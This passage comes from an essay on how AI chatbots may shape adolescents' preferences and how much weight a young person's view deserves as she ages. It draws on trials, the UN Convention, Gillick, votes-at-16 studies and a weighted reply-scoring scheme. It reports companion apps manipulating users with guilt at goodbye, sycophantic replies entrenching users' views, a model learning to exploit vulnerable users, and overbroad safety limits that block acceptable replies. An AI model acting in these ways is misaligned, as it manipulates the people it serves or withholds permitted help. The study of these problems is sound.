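Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, considers only policies that are "unambiguously desirable" (UD). From these, it selects one that no other beats for every version of the person. Help with fractions might pass the test. Nightly companionship would fail if even one possible version of her thought she would have been better off without it. Only doing nothing passes in Bob's case and in Diana's, although Diana might have benefited from the nudge.

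So each objective either permits influence that people may reasonably object to or rules out influence that could have helped. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no formula avoids both problems, but they are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a formula. Parents and teachers influence children, for example, and we judge them partly by how they do it.

### Experiments on adults

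The best evidence that repeated conversations change what people want from AI comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how "relationship-seeking" it was, meaning how much it expressed feelings, disclosed things about itself and showed interest in the user. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to different versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

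In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. But participants grew more attached over the month. Their sadness when conversations ended increased, and increased faster with relationship-seeking versions, though most of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also came to feel less understood. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

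A rater who meets a warm chatbot for the first time is therefore likely to overestimate how much she will like it later, and may not foresee that she will miss it more. If adolescents respond as adults did, they are also likely to overestimate how much they will later like relational chatbots.

Conversation can also change opinions. Wise and colleagues had 336 American adults discuss defence spending with a neutral chatbot or one that appealed to particular values to argue for a cut or an increase. All three chatbots used the same facts. On average, people's preferred budgets moved towards their chatbot's position. But a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot arguing for cuts resisted, as did more than half of the liberals who talked to the one arguing for increases. The researchers measured opinions straight after one conversation, and 178 of the 514 people they recruited are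 missing from the results. They also measured a spending preference, which is very different from a basic value.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), reports that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people surer of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict with someone else. This is the finding closest to the girl's quarrel. A chatbot that gives her reply B could therefore make her more confident that B was right.

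Some trials do not find growing dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. A follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming. In a smaller experiment, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, people felt no more dependent on AI after regular friendly chats than after keeping a journal. A month may be too short for dependence to develop, but these results count against the idea that companion chatbots are addictive for nearly everyone.

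Longer studies have weaker designs. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with people. However, the study did not randomly assign companionship, and it had to correct statistically for losing almost two-thirds of its sample. An earlier survey, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), also linked companionship to lower well-being but could not show which led to the other.

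### Studies of adolescents

Nagata and colleagues note that most studies of adolescents and generative AI collect data only once, so they can't show what caused what. They describe one study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse anxiety or depression later. This is some evidence against the claim that chatbots make teenagers unhappy. The study measured mental health, so it can't show whether chatbots change teenagers' values.

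In one experiment in the review, a virtual agent did sway adolescents' choices in the moment. Those who saw an avatar that encouraged risk took more risks, and those who saw one that discouraged it took fewer. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts or whether adults would have been swayed less.

Other studies suggest where lasting influence might occur. Blake and colleagues found that highly engaged young users of Character.AI used it partly to work out who they were. In posts analysed by Namvarpour and colleagues, teenagers also described exploring their identities. Researchers can't tell from such posts what a chatbot changed and what a teenager was already discovering about herself.

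Use in the British trial was also light, at 5 to 10 minutes a day, whereas Blake and colleagues cite figures from Character.AI that put average use at 75 minutes. A trial that asked 13-year-olds to spend over an hour a day with a companion for three years would be hard to justify, so the causal evidence will probably continue to come from lighter use, older people or shorter periods.

### Limiting the influence

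A developer can prohibit some kinds of influence even if training on users' reactions would reinforce them. An audit described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that five of six companion apps used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye, for example by making them feel guilty, and that this increased engagement. A system trained to keep people talking could learn the same tactic, so the developer should prohibit it and test for it after training. The prohibition should apply even if a teenager says she doesn't mind being begged to stay.

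Such limits cover only what designers anticipate, and they can be set in the wrong place. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants became most attached to moderately relationship-seeking versions of the AI, which a ban on extreme displays of affection would miss. Tests need to include conversations with users who seem young or dependent, because behaviour aimed at a few people may not show up in average scores.

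Asking adolescents about their preferences again every few months helps keep a developer from holding a 16-year-old to what she wanted at 13. It does less to guard against the chatbot's influence, since the chatbot may have shaped her new answers. The developer should record what she wants before she starts using the chatbot, ask again after she has taken a break from it, and ask separately whether she enjoys it, would miss it, and would like to use it less.

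Comparing her with less-exposed users gives an estimate of how she would have changed anyway. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the share of heavy users who would rather take a problem to a chatbot than to a friend rises from 20% at 13 to 45% at 16, while among light users it rises from 20% to 30%. The estimated influence is

$$(45 - 20) - (30 - 20) = 15 \text{ percentage points}$$

This estimate is right only if the two groups would otherwise have changed equally. The Chinese study gives a reason to doubt this, since distressed teenagers may choose heavier use. A developer could get a better estimate by randomly giving some consenting families a less relationship-seeking version, or by introducing a new feature to some users later than others. Friends of heavy users may still change along with them, which would make the influence look smaller than it is. The developer also can't tell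 from a 15-point gap whether the change was good, as Bob and Diana show.

The most direct way to break the loop is to leave minors' reactions out of training, including their ratings, how long they stay and how often they return. This reduces the reward for changing them but doesn't eliminate it, because age prediction will miss some minors, and in Williams and colleagues' simulation a small vulnerable group was enough for the model to learn to exploit it. A model that has learned to win approval from adults may also use the same methods on teenagers.

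If the developer stops there, adults alone again decide what a good reply is. The developer can avoid this by recruiting a separate panel of adolescents to spend an hour comparing prepared replies every few months. A model trained on their choices may still learn to flatter, so the fixed limits would have to stay. But the chatbot would have far less opportunity to change a panel member than a girl who talks to it every night.

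## Giving a young person's view more weight with age

A panel of adolescents may prefer one reply while parents and clinicians think another would be better for them. The developer then has to decide how much weight to give each side, and that weight should presumably differ between a 12-year-old and a 17-year-old. Courts, doctors and parliaments have long faced the same problem.

### Voice and interests in the UN Convention

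Three articles of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) bear on how much weight to give a child's views. Article 3 makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in actions concerning children. Article 12 gives every child who can form views the right to express them in all matters affecting the child, and requires states to give those views "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child". Article 5 protects parents' role in guiding their children in a way that fits each child's developing abilities.

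In *General comment No. 12, The right of the child to be heard* (2009), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child sees no tension between articles 3 and 12, because article 3 sets the goal and hearing the child is part of the method for reaching it. On this reading, experts who never ask adolescents anything haven't properly established what is in adolescents' interests.

The problem is harder than that, because everyone can listen carefully to the 14-year-old and still disagree with her about reply B. The committee says that if she can form views reasonably and independently, they must be a "significant factor" in the decision, but it doesn't say when they should prevail. It is more definite about procedure. States should presume that children can form views, and should not set a minimum age for hearing them. Age alone cannot determine how much a view counts. As a child learns more, her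 parents' direction should turn into reminders and advice, and later into a discussion between equals. After a decision, whoever made it should tell her how her views affected the outcome.

The committee also warns that parents, the most obvious representatives, may have a conflict of interest with their child. A developer that uses a parent as a proxy should therefore still ask the child.

In 2021, the committee applied these principles to digital life in General comment No. 25, asking states to ensure that digital service providers engage with children and consider their views when developing products. 5Rights Foundation (2026), a children's digital rights charity, cites the comment in its work on AI. UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and Children* (2025) draws on the Convention to set ten requirements for governments and companies, including safety, inclusion, and children's best interests and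 well-being.

UNICEF's *From principles to practice* describes a discussion whose participants agreed that children's voices matter in AI design but were unsure whether children should help test products, when to consult them, and whether caregivers or synthetic data could sometimes take their place. The Convention on the Rights of the Child binds states, not companies, and the United States has never ratified it, so for an American developer it is more a model to follow than a direct legal duty.

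### A fixed age, a test or a gradual increase

The simplest rule is a fixed age. In England, for example, people can consent to medical treatment from 16. Any such age is arbitrary, since nobody's judgment changes much overnight, and one age is unlikely to suit every decision. But a fixed age means nobody has to examine the person, which removes a test that officials could abuse. Several US states once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting.

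The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child welcomes fixed ages for medical consent, even though it rejects age as the only measure of how much weight a child's view should get. These positions are compatible if the fixed age guarantees older children the right to consent and doctors still give due weight to the informed views of younger children, as the committee asks.

English law also has a test of competence for individual decisions. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), Victoria Gillick challenged official guidance that allowed doctors to give contraceptive advice and treatment to under-16s without a parent's consent. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against her by three to two, holding that a child under 16 can consent to treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what it involves. A 14-year-old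 may therefore be able to consent to stitches but not to a complicated operation.

Passing the test does not always give her the final say. In *Re W* (1992), the Court of Appeal authorised treatment for a 16-year-old with anorexia who had refused it, and held that a court could override even a competent minor's refusal.

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed a sliding scale in *Deciding for Others* (1989). The more harm a choice is likely to do compared with the alternatives, the better the person must understand and reason about it before others have to accept their decision. A 12-year-old could choose a chatbot's tone, but would need to show much more understanding before a doctor let her stop taking insulin. The argument is that wrongly judging someone competent does more damage when the stakes are high.

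Oddly, a person can then be competent to accept a safe, effective treatment but not to refuse it, even though both answers require her to understand the same facts. Critics object that this makes an adult's opinion of her choice part of the test of her ability. It would be more candid to say that she understands and the doctor is overruling her anyway. The UN committee takes a weaker position. It says that assessing a child's maturity matters more when the outcome will affect her life more, but it doesn't say that the standard should rise.

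Competence tests would also be awkward for a chatbot. It would have to judge from a few messages whether a girl understands the likely results of an angry text, and make similar judgments about millions of other users. She could learn which answers pass the test. A more reliable test would require the company to collect more information about her, but one aim of protecting minors online is to collect less.

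Under the third rule, her view counts for more as she grows up. This avoids the overnight change and the pass-or-fail test, and is closest to the wording of article 12. But somebody has to choose the weights, and there may be no sensible compromise. If a girl wants an operation and her parents don't, she either has it or she doesn't. Compromise is easier in a chatbot's reply, which can help her write the message and also suggest that she wait until morning to send it.

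### What happened when 16-year-olds got the vote

Voting is a good test of the fixed-age rule because some countries have changed their voting age and researchers have studied the results. Austria lowered its general voting age to 16 in 2007. In *Are People More Inclined to Vote at 16 than at 18?*, Zeglovits and Aichholzer (2014) used official lists of who had voted, so they didn't have to rely on people's memory or honesty. They examined a sample of 5,411 people aged 16 to 25 in Vienna's 2010 election and all 3,304 eligible people of roughly those ages in the town of Krems in 2012.

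| Turnout | Aged 16–17 | Aged 18–20 | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 2010 | 64.2% | 56.3% | 67.6% |
| Krems, 2012 | 56.3% | 46.3% | 62.6% |

In both places, the youngest voters voted at a higher rate than slightly older first-time voters, perhaps because most still lived at home and went to school. Both elections were the second since the voting age was lowered, so novelty is unlikely to explain much of the difference. But Austria had also run awareness campaigns and strengthened civic education, and the voter lists can't separate the effects of these measures from that of the lower voting age.

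Turnout shows that 16-year-olds will vote, but not whether their votes express their views. Wagner, Johann and Kritzinger (2012), in *Voting at 16*, used Austrian survey data to examine how well people's votes matched their own political positions, and found that under-18s did about as well as older voters. This result is more relevant to a developer than turnout because it concerns the link between what a young person wants and what she picks, but it comes from only one country. Zeglovits (2013), in *Voting at 16?*, added results from a Norwegian trial and called the overall evidence on political maturity mixed.

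Scotland let 16- and 17-year-olds vote in the 2014 independence referendum and has let them vote in Scottish elections since 2015. For *Longer-Term Effects of Voting at Age 16*, Eichhorn and Huebner (2025) surveyed 863 people aged 16 to 31 after the 2021 Scottish Parliament election. After adjusting for age, social class, schooling and political discussion with family and friends, they found that those whose first chance to vote came at 16 or 17 had about twice the odds of saying they had voted in 2021. Doubling the odds would raise a 60% turnout to 75%. Excluding people who were still 16 or 17 barely changed the result.

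Voting for the first time at a younger age made no clear difference to whether people signed petitions, demonstrated or took part in other political activity. The turnout result also relies on what people reported about themselves in a survey that questioned them only once. Some of the early voters came of age during an unusually intense referendum campaign, although the comparison group included people who first voted in the same referendum at 18 or over.

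None of these studies compared 15, 16 and 17, so they don't show that 16 is a better line than the other two. The UK Parliament is now debating the *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), which would lower the voting age to 16. In early December 2026 the bill was still in committee in the House of Lords, with sittings listed up to 16 December. Until it becomes law and takes effect, people must be 18 to vote for the UK Parliament. According to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Votes at 16* (2026), the new age would apply to all UK elections and people could register from 14. Some peers want to keep 18, which is also the minimum age for standing for the House of Commons. Two others tabled an amendment to the bill that would replace "16" with "17", to make the government explain its choice.

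### Letting parents vote for their children

Lowering the voting age to 16 would still leave a 12-year-old without a vote. Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) propose that American parents cast extra votes on behalf of their children. They point out that children make up 23% of US citizens and are counted when states draw electoral districts, but have no votes to make politicians respond to their interests. Parents already look after those interests in most other parts of life.

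Corak (2012), in *How to give children the vote*, describes an earlier suggestion by the demographer Paul Demeny that each parent get an extra half vote per child. Two parents with two children would have two votes each. Corak would instead give each child's whole vote to the mother or, where appropriate, the parent with custody.

Stephanopoulos (2025), in *Give Young Adults the Vote*, accepts that leaving children out of the vote distorts policy but objects to having parents vote on their behalf. Parents are, on average, substantially more conservative than their children, so their proxy votes would often go against what the children want. He proposes instead giving more weight to the votes of young adults, whose views are presumably closer to children's.

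Kleinfeld and Sachs reply that voting should represent children's interests, even when parents and children disagree. They accuse Stephanopoulos of caring only about preferences, and of trying to estimate what children will prefer later. So the two sides are partly answering different questions. If the aim is to protect a 6-year-old's interests, the difference between her parents' votes and her own preferences is a weak objection, since she probably has no view on tax policy. At 16 she may have one, and her mother's vote could cancel it out.

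An AI developer with no adolescent raters faces the same choice. It can ask parents what would be good for adolescents, or give extra weight to 18- and 19-year-olds, hoping they resemble 15-year-olds. Neither method gives a 15-year-old any more influence than a 5-year-old.

### A weighted score for chatbot replies

A developer could turn the third rule into a procedure:

1. Remove any reply that breaks a fixed safety limit.
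2. Ask the young person to score the remaining replies from 0 to 10.
3. Ask a proxy to score the same replies by how good they would be for her.
4. Combine the scores with a weight, *w*, that rises with age, and choose the reply with the highest total.
5. Tell her the result and how her answer affected it.

The calculation is

$$\text{score} = w \times \text{her preference} + (1-w) \times \text{proxy's judgment}$$

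The third step has to ask about her interests. If the proxy predicted her choice instead, the formula would count her preference twice.

The quarrel example now includes a third reply, which helps her write the message now and suggests that she decide in the morning whether to send it. All the scores and weights here are invented. The weight given to her view rises by 0.1 a year, from 0.3 at age 12 to 0.7 at 16, while her scores and the proxy's stay the same.

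| Reply | Her score | Proxy's score | Total at 12 | Total at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait, then talk | 3 | 9 | **7.2** | 4.8 |
| B: send a message tonight | 9 | 3 | 4.8 | **7.2** |
| Mixed: write it now, decide tomorrow | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

She gets reply A at 12 and reply B at 16. She gets the mixed reply whenever *w* is between 1/3 and 2/3, which covers ages 13 to 15. If she also wanted help posting her friend's private photos, the safety limit would rule that out at every age.

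The result at 16 is fragile. With a weight of 0.65 instead of 0.7, the mixed reply would win by 7.0 to 6.9. The proxy can also gain influence by exaggerating. If he scores A at 10 and B at 0, B's total at 16 falls to 6.3 and the mixed reply wins. The developer could prevent this by rescaling the scores so that each person's worst option gets 0 and their best gets 10, but this would hide how much each person cares.

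### Choosing the weight

The right weight depends on why her view counts. One reason is that it is evidence of what is good for her. Suppose she and the proxy both try to estimate this, and their errors are independent and don't lean in either direction. The most accurate average then gives her a weight of

$$w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{her}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

where each *σ* is the typical size of that person's error. If she is typically off by 2 points at 12 and the proxy by 1, her weight should be 1/5. If her typical error falls to 1 by 16, it should be 1/2. On this view, she should never get more than half the weight until she becomes a better judge than the proxy.

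Adults don't lose the right to decide because their judgment is poor. A 30-year-old with bad judgment still decides whether to send a friend an angry message, because it is her life and her friendship. If the reason for raising *w* is a young person's growing claim to run their own life, *w* should reach 1 at adulthood however good the proxy is. Article 12 supports this reason at least in part, since it treats being heard as a right and not just as a way to improve decisions. A developer needs to state how far each reason influenced its weights, because better proxies would justify lowering *w* only under the first reason.

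Whoever sets the weight may also benefit from it. Llewelyn (2026), in *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age to 16*, reports that opponents accused ministers of "gerrymandering the franchise". A company could have similar motives. It would benefit from a high weight if teenagers prefer the replies that keep them talking, and from a low one if it mainly worries about complaints from parents. It could reduce suspicion by having a panel of adolescents, parents and clinicians set the weights, and publishing them before collecting any scores. The panel could ask adolescents how much say they want, as researchers did with the teenagers who had cancer.

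As the maturity tests showed, age is a weak guide to any one adolescent's maturity. It works better when the developer is choosing a default for all 14-year-olds, because individual differences partly average out. For personal settings, a reasonable compromise is to treat the weight given to an adolescent's view at her age as a minimum. She could get more say by showing that she understands a particular choice, but could not lose any by failing to. This would be unfair to some mature adolescents who are bad at explaining themselves, but less unfair than a test that everyone has to pass.

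Weights should also vary with the subject. A 12-year-old's view of whether a joke is patronising deserves more weight than her view of a diet, and a single number for each age would not reflect that difference.

### Whether she has any real say

In the example, the girl's opinion at 12 didn't affect the result, since Reply A would also have won if the developer had ignored her. A small weight matters only when the adult has no strong view. Suppose she scores a joking tone at 9 and a formal one at 4, while the proxy scores them at 6 and 7. With a weight of 0.3, the joking tone wins by 6.9 to 6.1. She can therefore settle questions of style at 12, but she will rarely get her way on questions that adults care about.

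That may be about right for a 12-year-old, but it becomes a problem if the company then claims to have followed young people's views. To check, the developer can rerun every decision with *w* set to zero and publish how often the result changes at each age. If it almost never changes at 16, the consultation is mostly symbolic.

Safety limits can take away her influence before anyone calculates a score. OpenAI's rules for teenagers, for example, put safety first even when it conflicts with other goals. That priority is easy to defend when it blocks instructions on self-harm. But if "safety" also covers every reply that might upset a friend or annoy a parent, it rules out reply B and the mixed reply, leaving her only reply A. UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* describes safety as the minimum requirement rather than the goal.

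Limits should therefore name specific serious harms, and the developer should have evidence that a type of reply causes them. The developer should also record how many replies each limit removes and how adolescents would have scored them. If one limit keeps removing the replies that 16-year-olds like best, it may be preventing harm as intended, or it may be too broad. Someone outside the company should review examples to decide which.

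### When an answer should expire

Elections are held repeatedly, so they can account for changing preferences. Nobody has to show that a vote cast at 18 will still reflect the voter's opinions at 40, because it counts only until the next election. A developer could likewise attach an expiry date to each answer it collects.

Retests can help set the date. Suppose (again, the numbers are invented) that 90% of 13-year-olds give the same answer to a paired comparison a week later, and 82% do so after a year. With two options, agreement can't be expected to fall below 50% unless people systematically reverse their views. If the part above 50% shrinks by a fifth each year, then after *t* years agreement will be

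$$0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.8^t$$

This gives about 76% after two years and 70% after three. A developer that requires 75% agreement should ask again after about two years and compare the new answers with the forecast, because preferences don't always change at a constant rate. Adults' answers should expire under the same rule, though probably later.

How long an answer stays current depends on whether it represents a person or an age group. If a girl chooses a conversational style at 13, her choice may be out of date when she is 15. But if a developer surveys 1,000 13-year-olds to set a default for that age, the default should apply to the next year's 13-year-olds, not follow the original group to 15. It goes out of date only when 13-year-olds in general start to want something different. The developer needs to survey a new sample of 13-year-olds to detect that shift, and to survey the same people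 again to learn how individuals change. It therefore needs to store the respondent's age and the date with each answer.

Some events should bring the date forward, such as a major change to the chatbot or a request from the girl. But the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child warns against interviewing children more often than necessary, especially about harmful experiences. A company that asked often would also be tempted to keep asking until it got the answer it wanted. Fixing the dates in advance would make that harder.

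She may also ignore the request. The committee treats expressing a view as a choice and not an obligation, so the decision shouldn't go back to her parents just because she hasn't answered. For something minor like tone, the developer can keep her old setting and remind her that she can change it. For anything more serious, it could, until she answers, use the current default for her age, which other adolescents have helped to set.
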